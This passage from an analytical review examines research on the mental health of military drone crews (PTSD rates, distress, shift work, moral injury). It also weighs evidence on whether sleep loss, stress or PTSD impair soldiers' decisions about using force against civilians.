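A proper test would begin before recruits take part in their first strike. Researchers would measure their reactions to strike footage and to ordinary upsetting or happy scenes, ask their partners what they are like at home, and repeat this every six months for several years. They would also test surveillance-only crews in the same way and keep tracking people who quit. If an operator's reactions faded only for strike footage, she would be desensitised. If she also stopped responding to her partner's good news, a clinician should see her. If her feelings stayed the same but she began to talk about killings as something the system did, moral disengagement would be the more likely explanation.

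## What do isolation, shift work and repeated exposure do to operators' mental health?

Campo asked crew members about particular strikes, but most other researchers have asked operators more general questions, such as how they have slept, felt and got on with other people over the past week or month. Nearly all of these studies cover American Predator and Reaper drone crews. In the questionnaire studies, between 1% and 6% of crew members have symptoms that suggest PTSD, which is at or below the low end of the range for soldiers returning from war. Poor sleep, exhaustion and general distress are much more common.

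The US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed Predator and Reaper crews in 2010 and 2012. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) compared the two surveys in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at the PTSD answers from what is almost certainly the same 2012 survey. For *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) questioned drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event at work. In Israel, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to a small group of air force operators for *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*.

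Two other teams used medical records. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, compared enlisted operators with the army's other enlisted soldiers. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013) reports that Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. An Australian review, Wallace and Costello's *Eye in the sky*, gives their detailed results.

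| Study and date of data | Who took part | Response rate, if known | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force survey, 2010 | 670 drone crew | 39% | Questionnaires on paper | About 20% highly distressed; 5% with high PTSD scores |
| US Air Force survey, 2012 | 1,094 drone crew | 49% | Anonymous online questionnaires | 10.72% highly distressed; 1.57% with high PTSD scores |
| Second analysis of the 2012 survey | 1,084 drone crew | 49% | Same PTSD questionnaire, scored by pattern of symptoms | 4.3% with moderate to extreme symptoms that fit PTSD |
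| Israeli air force, 2014 | 41 operators | Unknown | Anonymous questionnaires | Average scores below clinical cut-offs; 22% with mild depression |
| US Air Force survey, published 2019 | 715 personnel exposed to trauma | Unknown | Online questionnaire | 6.15% with symptoms that fit PTSD |
| US Army records, 2012–14 | 2,856 enlisted operators | Not applicable | Diagnoses | 3.26% with PTSD, against 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |
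| US Air Force records, 2003–11 | 709 drone pilots | Not applicable | Diagnoses and counselling | 8.2% with any mental health problem; three pilots with PTSD |

For comparison, Chappelle and Goodman's team put the rate of PTSD among military personnel returning from deployment at 10–18%, though other estimates are as low as 4%. About 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in a given year.

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, the 2026 medical review, wrongly credits Nelson and colleagues with finding PTSD in 8.2% of army drone operators within 24 months. They found it in 3.26%, and 8.2% appears nowhere in their results. It matches Otto and Webber's rate for any recorded mental health problem among Air Force pilots, including marital trouble that needed only counselling. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues' review, *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, also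 gives 8.2%, but for mental health diagnoses of all kinds in operators' first two years, so the 24 months may come from there.

### Why the rates differ

The 2012 survey produced two PTSD rates, 1.57% and 4.3%, apparently from the same answers. Crew members rated 17 symptoms from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), for a total between 17 and 85. Under one scoring rule, a total of 50 or more meant high risk, and 17 people reached it. The other rule followed the diagnostic manual of the time and required ratings of 3 or more on at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance or numbing, and two of heightened arousal. Someone who rated those six symptoms 3 and the rest 1 would meet this rule with a total of only 29. Forty-seven people met it, including all 17 high scorers.

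Researchers who want to avoid counting healthy people as ill prefer the cut-off of 50. Wallace and Costello defend the looser rule because people with partial symptoms may develop the full disorder later, and this delayed form may be more common in the military. Neither rule is enough for a diagnosis, which requires a clinician to interview the person. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues used interviews in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*. According to Gal and colleagues, the study found no current case of PTSD caused by remote warfare, but did find raised levels of distress, depression and anxiety.

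Medical records have the opposite weakness, since they leave out people who don't see a doctor. Wallace and Costello cite research finding that military personnel were two to four times as likely to report symptoms of a mental disorder in anonymous surveys as in health checks that were not anonymous. Aircrew have particular reasons to keep quiet, as a pilot may fear that a diagnosis will ground him. Chappelle and McDonald's team add worries about promotion and security clearance. Even a promise of anonymity may not reassure people. Gal and colleagues point out that Israel's drone community is small, so some of their 41 volunteers may have worried that coworkers could identify them.

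Hidden symptoms complicate the army result, which is otherwise the most reassuring one. After adjusting for age, sex, length of service, combat deployment and other differences, Nelson and colleagues found that operators' risk of a PTSD diagnosis was 34% lower than other soldiers'. If both groups hide symptoms equally, the comparison is fair even though both rates are too low, but if operators hide more, it understates their relative risk. Operators were also less likely to be screened for PTSD. Among soldiers who were screened, operators' scores were about the same as everyone else's after adjusting for other differences.

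The definition of PTSD has also changed. The manual in force in 2012 required that a person had responded to the event with intense fear, helplessness or horror, which suits a soldier under mortar fire better than an operator who felt guilty, or felt nothing, after a strike. The current manual dropped that requirement. It also counts what people see on a screen at work, so the 2026 review goes too far when it says that operators often don't meet the exposure requirement. Operators themselves may believe that their exposure doesn't count. Norrholm and colleagues describe Jane, who spent years reviewing videos of drone accidents and unintended deaths for safety investigations. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later had nightmares about being inside the events she had watched. When a clinician told her that she had PTSD, she answered that she had "just watched videos"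 and couldn't have it.

Some operators have symptoms of PTSD but not the full pattern. Phillips and colleagues (2019) surveyed British crews for *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*. Norrholm and colleagues report that none of the 40 people in that study had probable PTSD, but 30% had some symptoms of it. The absence of cases does not contradict the American results, because if the true rate were 4.3%, a random sample of 40 would contain no cases about 17% of the time.

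About half of the American crews did not answer the 2012 survey. The overall rate of PTSD symptoms would be about 2% if none of the nonrespondents had them, and nearly 9% if nonrespondents were three times as likely as respondents to have them. Distressed people might have answered in order to be heard, or avoided the survey, and nobody knows which was more common.

### How many operators say they feel numb?

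One of the 17 symptoms in the questionnaire is feeling emotionally numb or unable to have loving feelings for people close to you. In the 2012 survey, 8% to 10% of crew members said this had bothered them at least moderately in the past month, depending on how one reads the published table. Only 29 of them also had the full pattern of PTSD symptoms. The PTSD rate therefore leaves out most of the operators who reported numbness, so a low rate is poor evidence that few operators are numb.

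The question comes closer to measuring emotional numbing, as opposed to desensitisation, than most of Campo's questions do, because it covers feelings for family and friends. But an operator who is simply exhausted after a night shift might also answer yes. Chappelle and colleagues had no comparison group and no answers from these crew members before they started the job. The survey therefore shows that some operators, up to one in ten, experience numbness, but it cannot show that drone work caused it.

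Other symptoms were at least as common. About a third of crew members had trouble sleeping, 14% felt distant or cut off from other people, and 12% had difficulty concentrating. The same paper cites an earlier study of burnout among 296 Predator and Reaper operators. Depending on the group, 14% to 26% had high levels of exhaustion, meaning they felt burned out, drained or used up at least once a week, and 7% to 17% were highly cynical about whether their work mattered.

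### Too few people and too many hours

When the Air Force asked crews in two surveys to name their main sources of stress at work, crews in both named low staffing, long hours and rotating shifts. They described six-day weeks, runs of four 12-hour shifts, cancelled leave, and moves between day, evening and night work every 30 days. In the 2012 survey, they also named administrative jobs on top of their flying duties. No one that year listed combat or weapon strikes as a top source of stress.

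The figures for distress fit these complaints. Chappelle and colleagues used a 45-item questionnaire about mood, relationships and daily life over the past week, and counted anyone who scored 63 or more out of 180 as highly distressed. Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were roughly twice as likely as others to reach that score, as were shift workers and people who had been in the job for more than two years. Those working long hours were also about four times as likely to have high PTSD scores, but with only 17 such people, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 11.

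The paper calls its shift-work group "swing or night" workers, but the second analysis breaks down the shifts in more detail, and the totals nearly match only if the group includes about 350 people on eight- or twelve-hour day shifts. The difference found for this group may therefore come from working shifts at all, rather than from working at night.

Long hours could harm analysts both by cutting into sleep and family time and by increasing the time they spend watching people get hurt. The survey did not record which events anyone had seen, so it cannot separate the effects of fatigue from those of exposure. Hours worked and time in the job together explained only about 3% of the variation in who had the PTSD pattern.

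Killing may still trouble crews even though nobody put it on the list. Crews were asked for their main sources of occupational stress and were told that commanders would use the results to improve working conditions. That gave them good reason to mention the rota, which a commander can change.

Between the two surveys, the proportion of highly distressed crew members fell from about 20% to 11%. Meanwhile, the Air Force had placed psychologists in drone units, and some commanders had made shifts more predictable. Those changes may have helped, but the share of people working over 50 hours rose slightly, from 35% to 39%. The researchers also switched from a paper survey handed out in person to an online one, which could explain part of the fall.

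### Isolation and the drive home

Soldiers sent overseas usually travel, live and return home together. Wallace and Costello summarise Hernando Ortega's argument that this shared experience protects them against combat stress. American drone crews lack that shared experience because they go home after each shift, an arrangement the military calls being "deployed in garrison". In the 2010 survey, crews named balancing their combat role with domestic life among their main sources of stress.

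Because much of the work is classified, an operator who comes home shaken may be unable to tell his wife why. Crews also have little chance to recover between missions, since they may go back on shift the next day, and their "deployment" can last for years. Norrholm and colleagues describe Tom, a former Reaper sensor operator who guided a missile into a house and then saw a wounded man run out carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom later avoided birthday parties and cookouts because there would be children there.

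This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about long hours. If returning to family life were the main strain, married operators should be more distressed than single ones, but the 2012 survey found no such difference. Families may relieve as much strain as they cause. Shift work can also isolate operators, wherever their aircraft are flying, because someone who sleeps through the day and works on Saturdays will soon lose touch with friends.

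Army drone operators often belong to the units they support, and about 58% of those in Nelson and colleagues' study had deployed to a combat zone. Their lower rate of PTSD diagnoses is consistent with Ortega's argument, but it could also be because they mostly fly smaller drones at shorter range and many never fire a weapon. A better test would compare crews who fly the same missions from home and from a base overseas.

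### Civilian deaths and the feeling of responsibility

Chappelle and Goodman's team asked the 715 people in their 2019 survey about specific events, which the earlier surveys had not done. Two kinds of event predicted PTSD symptoms. One was seeing enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, which crews can often do nothing to prevent, and the other was feeling partly responsible for bystanders' injury or death. The more such events people reported, the more likely they were to have symptoms, and it made no difference whether anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders. Working more than 50 hours a week also predicted symptoms, as it had in 2012.

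This result is compatible with crews' complaints about the rota. A bad rota wears down most of a squadron a little, whereas watching a child die may badly affect a few people, whose distress would hardly show up in a list of the most common complaints. The 6.15% rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.3%, because everyone in the 2019 survey had already witnessed something traumatic.

The direction of cause is less clear for feelings of responsibility than for what operators saw, because exaggerated self-blame is itself a symptom of PTSD in the current diagnostic manual. An operator who develops PTSD for other reasons might later come to feel responsible for a strike. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask operators how responsible they feel soon after the strike and then track their symptoms over time.

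*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether support from peers and leaders protects drone personnel against moral injury. It used questionnaires from about 370 personnel and ran 128 analyses, one for each combination of 16 types of disturbing event, the two sources of support and four measures of moral injury.

Moral injury was about twice as strongly related to what people had seen as to the support they had. It was most strongly linked to events that harmed civilians or left people feeling responsible. Support from leaders was mainly linked to feeling less betrayed.

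The researchers also tested whether the same event does less damage to someone with supportive colleagues. If support had no such effect, about six of the 128 analyses would still have shown one by chance. Two to three times as many did, but the effects were weak and not all in the hoped-for direction. In some analyses, the benefit of support changed as exposure rose. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that people may feel pressure not to disappoint colleagues they value, or that those with the worst experiences may already have left.

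The link between civilian deaths and moral injury is probably weaker than it looks, because the scale used to measure moral injury includes questions about whether people have witnessed or done things they consider wrong. People who have watched more civilians die will almost inevitably score higher on these questions, whether or not they suffer from it.

### Does it get worse with time?

Operators who had served longer reported more symptoms in the surveys, which suggests that repeated exposure does not simply harden people. In 2012, crew members with more than two years in the job were about 2.6 times as likely as newer ones to have symptoms that fit PTSD. In Israel, operators with over three years' service averaged 5.7 on a depression scale, compared with 2.6 for the others.

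The Israeli difference is small in practical terms, because scores up to 8 on that scale count as normal. Gal and colleagues also compared only 29 experienced operators with 12 newer ones on many measures, so some differences would appear by chance. They suggest that general burnout may explain the result as well as combat footage does, since pressure in the Israeli force rises with seniority. Still, the rise in symptoms is worth taking seriously, because the worst-affected operators are probably the most likely to leave, which would make the remaining veterans look healthier.

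An operator may become desensitised to strikes even as her mental health worsens. Her heart may stop racing during strikes in the same year that she begins to sleep badly and lose interest in her friends. Britain's Independent Medical Expert Group, which advises the defence ministry, has recommended long-term studies of how killing affects drone teams' mental health.

The United States has ordered a broader study of drone personnel, though it may not follow them over time. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury, and to examine shift work, lost sleep, isolation, emotional disengagement and exposure to civilian deaths. The study must include the people who analyse images and assess targets, and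 compare drone personnel with other combat aircrew and with ground combat troops.

Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) confirms that the final act, which became law on 18 December 2025, kept the requirement. The Pentagon has a year from that date to give Congress the unclassified results. An expert told DefenseScoop that the study would probably reveal little about the kind of short-range drone fighting seen in Ukraine, because American troops have done little of it.

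### A team of ten

A strike usually involves a pilot, a sensor operator, analysts, a lawyer and commanders, so it matters how distress is spread across a team. If each member of a ten-person team has a 10.72% chance of being highly distressed, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is highly distressed is 0.8928^10, or about 32%. The chance that at least one is highly distressed is therefore about 68%.

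This is less alarming than it sounds, because any sizeable group of workers is likely to include someone who is going through a difficult time. Wallace and Costello report that 11% of airmen in non-combat jobs were highly distressed in the 2010 survey, so the same calculation gives a 69% chance that at least one in a group of ten is highly distressed.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Members of a team work the same rota under the same commander and may have watched the same child die, so their distress will tend to cluster. Suppose half of all teams are overworked and 18% of their members are highly distressed, while the rate in the other half is about 3.4%. The overall rate is still 10.72%, but the chance that a randomly chosen team has at least one highly distressed member falls to 58%, and the chance that it has three or more rises from 8% to 13%. Clustering therefore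 leaves more teams with no highly distressed members, but also more with several at once, who may be less able to cover for one another.

Someone with a high distress score may still be fit to work. The questionnaire covers relationships and general quality of life, so an operator going through a divorce might score above 63 and still check every doorway before a strike. A colleague who sleeps well but feels very little about anything might score far below that. Chappelle and McDonald's team thought it reasonable to expect that distress would raise the risk of mistakes, but their survey did not measure job performance.

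## Do stress, exhaustion and numbness make decisions about force worse?

Strain undermines human control of weapons only if it impairs people's judgement and the impaired judgement leads them to harm someone they should have spared. Rates of distress among drone crews don't show how well those crews decide about strikes. There is good evidence that severe sleep loss impairs judgement, including the ability to foresee harm to civilians. The evidence on sudden stress is mixed. In surveys of American soldiers in Iraq, mistreatment of civilians was more closely linked to combat and aggression than to PTSD, but the surveys did not measure numbness separately.

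Almost all of this evidence comes from cadets, ground troops, police officers and students. Campo's interviews, the Air Force surveys and the army's medical records covered drone crews, but none compared an operator's state of mind with the quality of their decisions about strikes.

### Foreseeing harm after five days of little sleep

The experiment that comes closest to an operator's work took place in ship simulators in Norway. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested 62 first-year naval cadets twice, once rested and once after five days on about two and a half hours' sleep a day. Half did the rested exercise first and half the sleep-deprived one, so practice should not have favoured either condition. Each time, the cadets heard an intelligence briefing, planned an operation for 20 minutes, and then had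 ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might come up. Moral problems were those involving distinction, proportionality, using no more force than necessary, or the treatment of prisoners. Three experts, who did not know which answers came from tired cadets, rated how likely each problem was and how serious it would be.

The cadets listed about three moral problems each when rested and about two when tired. Their total scores for likelihood and seriousness fell by 0.77 of a standard deviation, a large effect for a psychology experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tired cadet scored lower than about 78% of rested cadets. Tactical foresight fell by the same amount, so exhaustion seems to have dulled the cadets' thinking in general, with no special effect on their moral thinking.

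The average importance of the problems they did list fell only slightly, possibly by chance. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made the obvious concerns, such as limiting civilian casualties, almost automatic. If so, an exhausted officer would still ask whether there were civilians in the house, but might not wonder whether eight men carrying something long and flat were on their way to a funeral.

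This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the same people took part in both conditions and the raters did not know which was which. But the cadets only made lists, and the researchers did not measure what they went on to do in the simulator. Tired people may write less because writing is a chore, and may still notice a child when she appears. Two and a half hours' sleep a day is also more typical of a hard field exercise than of a squadron that goes home after each shift, although the paper cites a study of deployed officers who slept only four hours a day for months.

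### Rules and principles on the night shift

Tired people also seem to weigh moral reasons differently. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, gave 71 Norwegian naval and army cadets five moral dilemmas, both when rested and after the same regime of two and a half hours' sleep a night. They measured how much the cadets relied on general principles such as fairness, on rules and established order, and on self-interest. When short of sleep, the cadets relied much less on principles and much more on rules. Their reliance on self-interest did not change overall.

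The 24 cadets who had reasoned most from principle when rested lost much of that ability when sleep-deprived, while the 23 who had done so least showed no change. But people selected for very high or low scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, so the first group would seem to lose more even if exhaustion affected everyone equally. The difference therefore does not establish that sleep loss does most damage to the best moral thinkers.

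A drone crew's night shift is much milder than a Norwegian field exercise, and ordinary night work appears to have a smaller effect. In *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (Sunde, Harris and colleagues, 2024), 30 young adults, mostly students, worked simulated shifts from 11 p.m. to 6.45 a.m. and slept at home. At 3.30 a.m. on the second night, they read five dilemmas, rated 12 considerations for each and ranked the four that mattered most to them. Their score for principled reasoning averaged 46 out of 100, against 51 in the daytime, a drop of roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. Their score for reasoning from rules rose from 23 to 27.

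Even this modest difference is uncertain. Everyone took the daytime test last, after working through the dilemmas twice at night, so familiarity may have raised the daytime score.

Relying on rules is not always worse either. The psychological theory behind these tests ranks principles above rules, so a shift towards rules counts as a decline by definition. A tired officer who remembers only that she must never target civilians will get some decisions right, but she will have more trouble with proportionality, because there is no rule for how many bystanders are too many. The drone crew in Uruzgan went wrong partly by following rules narrowly, treating the conditions for a strike as a list to complete.

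### Slower answers and worse guesses

William Killgore and his colleagues kept 26 healthy adults awake for 53 hours at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007) reports that the participants became slower to answer emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save others. They did not become significantly slower on less emotional dilemmas or on questions with no moral content, so they were not just slower at everything. Killgore thought sleep loss had made it harder for them to combine emotion with reasoning.

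Sleep loss also made participants more willing to judge a difficult course of action appropriate, according to Olsen and colleagues' summary of the experiment. People with high emotional intelligence changed less. In the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*, Killgore cautions that none of this shows a decline in "morality" or in the quality of moral beliefs. All 26 participants took the test rested first, so it is hard to separate the effect of lost sleep from the effect of having taken the test before. Sunde and colleagues mention another study in which a single night without sleep did not produce the same slowing.

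Like decision inertia, this slowness is more dangerous to civilians if a weapon will attack unless somebody stops it.

Lost sleep also worsens quick intuitive judgements. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009) describes a test of 49 West Point cadets, who had to sort things into categories by combining several features at a glance. The 28 who slept between the two sessions improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, as one would expect with practice. The 21 who stayed awake got slightly worse, by 2.4 points, so the difference between the two groups' changes was almost seven points. An analyst who has to tell a farmer from a fighter by his clothes, his walk and what he carries makes a similar judgement, though with more time.

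Milder sleep loss may also matter. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review, describes an experiment in which people who slept five to six hours a night for a week, as many shift workers do, cheated more. But cheating for personal gain is different from overlooking a child, and the review found few studies of ethical decisions. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier choices, and a survey of 679 American soldiers in Afghanistan that linked poor sleep to accidents and mistakes. The soldiers reported their own sleep and mistakes, so those already upset about a mistake may have remembered sleeping worse than they did.

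Laboratory studies may still underestimate the danger. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes the long-standing puzzle that lost sleep had only small effects on decision-making in the laboratory, yet investigators partly blamed tired operators for the Chernobyl disaster and the grounding of the *Exxon Valdez*. One explanation is that laboratory tasks are too simple to expose the problem. Another is that investigators look for tiredness after a disaster but not after the thousands of night shifts on which nothing went wrong.

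### What combat exercises add

Sleep loss builds up over days, whereas acute stress can arrive in seconds. Harris Lieberman and his colleagues studied sleep loss in two groups of American troops during exercises that imitated combat. One group was Army Rangers officers with an average of nine years' service, and the other was younger men trying to qualify for the Navy SEALs. Both groups became much worse at every task, including tests of reaction time, vigilance, memory and logical reasoning. *The fog of war* describes the losses as greater than those alcohol intoxication typically causes. The Rangers' longer service does not seem to have protected them.

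These results are dramatic, but they don't isolate the effects of stress. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, note that field studies mix the effects of stress with those of lost sleep, fatigue, heat and dehydration. An operator in an air-conditioned control room may be short of sleep and under pressure, but not hot or dehydrated. The tests also had nothing to do with morality. They make it very likely that exhausted, frightened people will miss things on a screen, but they don't show which things.

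One drawback of experiments on moral dilemmas is that healthy, rested people disagree about the answers. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a scenario in which a commander must decide whether to open a military camp to civilians fleeing shelling. About 80% of the military participants refused, while the civilian participants split about evenly. That gap is larger than most of the effects of sleep loss, and it more likely reflects role and training than impaired judgement. If strain shifted officers' answers by the same amount, the shift alone would not show that they had become worse at deciding.

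### Wrongful shots and missed threats

Shoot/don't-shoot exercises avoid this problem because they have right answers. The two possible mistakes are firing at someone harmless (a false alarm) and holding fire when the threat is real (a miss). Stress can increase false alarms by making people worse at telling threats from harmless people, or by making them readier to fire.

Researchers separate the two with a measure called sensitivity, or *d′*. To calculate it, they take the proportion of real threats a person shoots and the proportion of harmless people the person shoots, convert each into standard deviations on a bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. Imagine a soldier who faces 100 attackers and 100 bystanders:

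| Soldier's state | Attackers shot | Bystanders shot | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Readier to fire | 90 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 70 | 30 | 1.0 |

The soldier who is readier to fire shoots 14 more bystanders than he does when calm, although he can tell the two groups apart just as well. A test of his eyesight or attention would show nothing wrong. This kind of change matters legally because, under Additional Protocol I, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

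Cantelon and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, people threatened with an electric shock shot more enemies but also more friends. In their own experiment, 79 male soldiers stood in a virtual reality system while computer-generated figures walked towards them in friendly or enemy camouflage. The researchers blended the two patterns so that in the hardest cases a uniform was 51% one and 49% the other. A belt gave the soldiers a shock for wrong answers in one session and only a vibration in the other. The threat of shocks affected how quickly the soldiers decided and how sure they felt, but it did not make them worse at telling friend from foe or more inclined to fire.

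This is only partly reassuring. The soldiers' heart rates rose, but they did not report feeling more stressed, and each had helped to choose a shock level that he could tolerate. The belt also shocked them equally for both kinds of mistake, so they had no reason to prefer one over the other. In a real fight, a soldier who wrongly holds fire may die, while wrongly firing harms somebody else.

Police research has used harsher methods. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 studies that tracked officers' eye movements, eight of which examined stress. In some, a device fired plastic pellets at officers' legs, which raised their average anxiety rating from 3.1 to 7.1. In another, officers' shooting accuracy fell from 85% to 80% when they came under return fire. But shooting accuracy only measures whether officers hit their target, not whether they chose the right person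 to shoot.

*A Reasonable Officer* separates the errors more usefully. In its scenario, a man with a knife threatens to harm himself. Later, after officers have shot him, a bystander quickly pulls out a phone, points it at them and says that they are filming. Of about 122 police officers, 14 shot the man while he was threatening only himself, and 25 shot the bystander. Five did both. The officers' level of training, years of service and physical reaction to stress all helped to predict who would shoot the man with the knife. Surprisingly, the odds of this mistake rose by 12% with each year of service, so they were about three times as high for an officer with ten more years than a colleague. Perhaps experienced officers had learned to treat any knife as a threat to themselves. All the officers went through the same tense scenario, so the study cannot show how many would have fired if they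 had been calm.

High error rates are common in such exercises. In two of the three scenario types in *Heart rate of fire*, someone shot a person who posed no threat in about a fifth of runs, compared with 6% in the third.

Fear does not always make people fire too soon. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites research which found that Norwegian police in real confrontations tended to hold fire until a threat became an actual attack. Waiting can be dangerous. In one experiment, a suspect with a lowered gun needed about 360 milliseconds to raise it and shoot, while an officer who was already aiming needed 380 to respond.

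Nobody on the ground can shoot a drone crew, so the crew never has to decide whether to fire while their own lives are at risk. The pressure that makes a police officer shoot someone holding a phone may therefore be missing from a control room, or may appear only when the crew can hear troops in trouble on the radio. Shoot/don't-shoot studies give moderate evidence that fear for one's own life can lead to more wrongful shots, but they are weak evidence about drone operators.

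### Soldiers who mistreated civilians in Iraq

Unlike simulations, surveys of soldiers at war cover harm that people really did. In the late summer and autumn of 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and, for the first time, asked how they had treated civilians. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the army's press release (Harben, 2007), reports that about 10% said they had damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary. Those who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or had signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

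In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official praised troops who had hostile thoughts about civilians for not acting on them. The finding that 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreatment contradicts her, and the true figure for soldiers may have been higher. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that, of the same 1,320 soldiers, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, 6% had hit or kicked someone, and 37% had insulted or cursed at civilians. These results fit the 10% figure only if almost no marines admitted to any mistreatment, so the army must have counted mistreatment differently in at least one of the two accounts.

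Being "nearly twice as likely" does not mean that poor mental health caused the mistreatment, because combat could have caused both, which statisticians call confounding. Soldiers who fight more are more likely to develop PTSD, and they also spend more time among civilians and have more reason to be enraged.

Warner and colleagues tested for it in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade, about three months after a course in battlefield ethics. Twenty-eight of the soldiers had damaged property or hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily. The researchers first looked at each possible cause alone, then compared soldiers who were alike in combat exposure, mental health, time outside the base, age, rank and other respects. An odds ratio of 1 means that a factor makes no difference. The percentages here follow from the published counts:

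| Factor | Mistreatment among soldiers with it | Among those without it | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms above the cut-off | 19% | 5% | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Depression symptoms above the cut-off | 15% | 5% | 3.65 | 2.88 |
| Over 20 hours a week outside the base | 12% | 4% | 2.89 | 1.11 |

After adjustment, the link between PTSD and mistreatment disappeared completely, but the link with combat remained. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. The researchers conclude that misconduct is associated with intense combat and not with PTSD, contrary to a common belief.

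The conclusion is fair for this sample, but it rests on 28 people, only eight of whom had PTSD. With so few cases and so many factors to adjust for, the true effect of PTSD could be well above or below zero. The result for depression also deserves more attention than it received. After adjustment, depressed soldiers still had nearly three times the odds of mistreating someone, and the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The depression questionnaire asks about tiredness, poor concentration and loss of interest, which resemble the strain that might wear down an operator.

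Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*. They estimated how strongly each of several factors was linked to unethical conduct after accounting for the others. The figure was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for having witnessed atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for PTSD. Read in the usual way, the 0.30 means that a soldier one standard deviation above average in aggression would be 0.30 of a standard deviation above average in unethical conduct, all else being equal.

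This analysis may make PTSD look less harmful than it is. Irritability and angry outbursts are symptoms of PTSD. If PTSD makes a soldier aggressive and that aggression leads him to hit a shopkeeper, the disorder has contributed to the blow. But comparing soldiers who are equally aggressive removes that contribution, and PTSD gets a score near zero. The high score for aggression also has a weakness. Kicking a civilian is itself an aggressive act, so the finding that aggressive soldiers kick more civilians is nearly circular.

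### Can soldiers report their own misconduct?

All these surveys depend on what soldiers were willing to admit, although anonymity helps. Official records would probably be less reliable, since in 2006 only 36% of soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a civilian, and only 44% for injuring or killing an innocent one.

The wording of the questions may also have led some soldiers to underreport misconduct. Soldiers had to say whether they had damaged property or hit someone "when it was not necessary", a partly subjective phrase that Warner and colleagues chose to encourage honest answers. But a soldier whose moral judgement has worn away may think all the force he used was necessary, and sincerely answer no. If numbness stops people from seeing harm as harm, a survey like this could miss misconduct by the numbest soldiers and so understate the link between numbness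 and misconduct.

Mistreating civilians may also have caused some of the soldiers' symptoms, rather than the reverse. The 2008 questionnaire asked about symptoms in the past month and conduct over the past three, so some of the mistreatment probably came before the symptoms. A soldier who beats a prisoner may sleep badly because of it. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010) makes this more plausible. Of 2,797 soldiers back from Iraq, 40% said they had killed or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers had more symptoms of PTSD, more anger and more trouble with alcohol and relationships, even after the researchers accounted for combat exposure. Killing in war is not the same as mistreating civilians, but if killing can leave a soldier angry and distressed, mistreating civilians can too.

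In the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical behaviour. This is weak evidence of an effect of accumulated strain, because the survey asked what they had done since arriving, and soldiers who had been there for ten months had had more time to do something wrong. Their lower willingness to report a colleague for mistreating a civilian is stronger evidence, because that attitude does not accumulate over time as past acts do.

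The mistreatment in these surveys is mostly physical and done in anger, such as a soldier kicking a man in front of him. A drone operator cannot do that, and the mistake to fear from her is one made calmly, such as approving a strike without asking who else is in the house. The surveys are reasonable evidence that combat and anger lead to misconduct at close range, but poor evidence about misjudged strikes.

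### A PTSD score does not measure numbness

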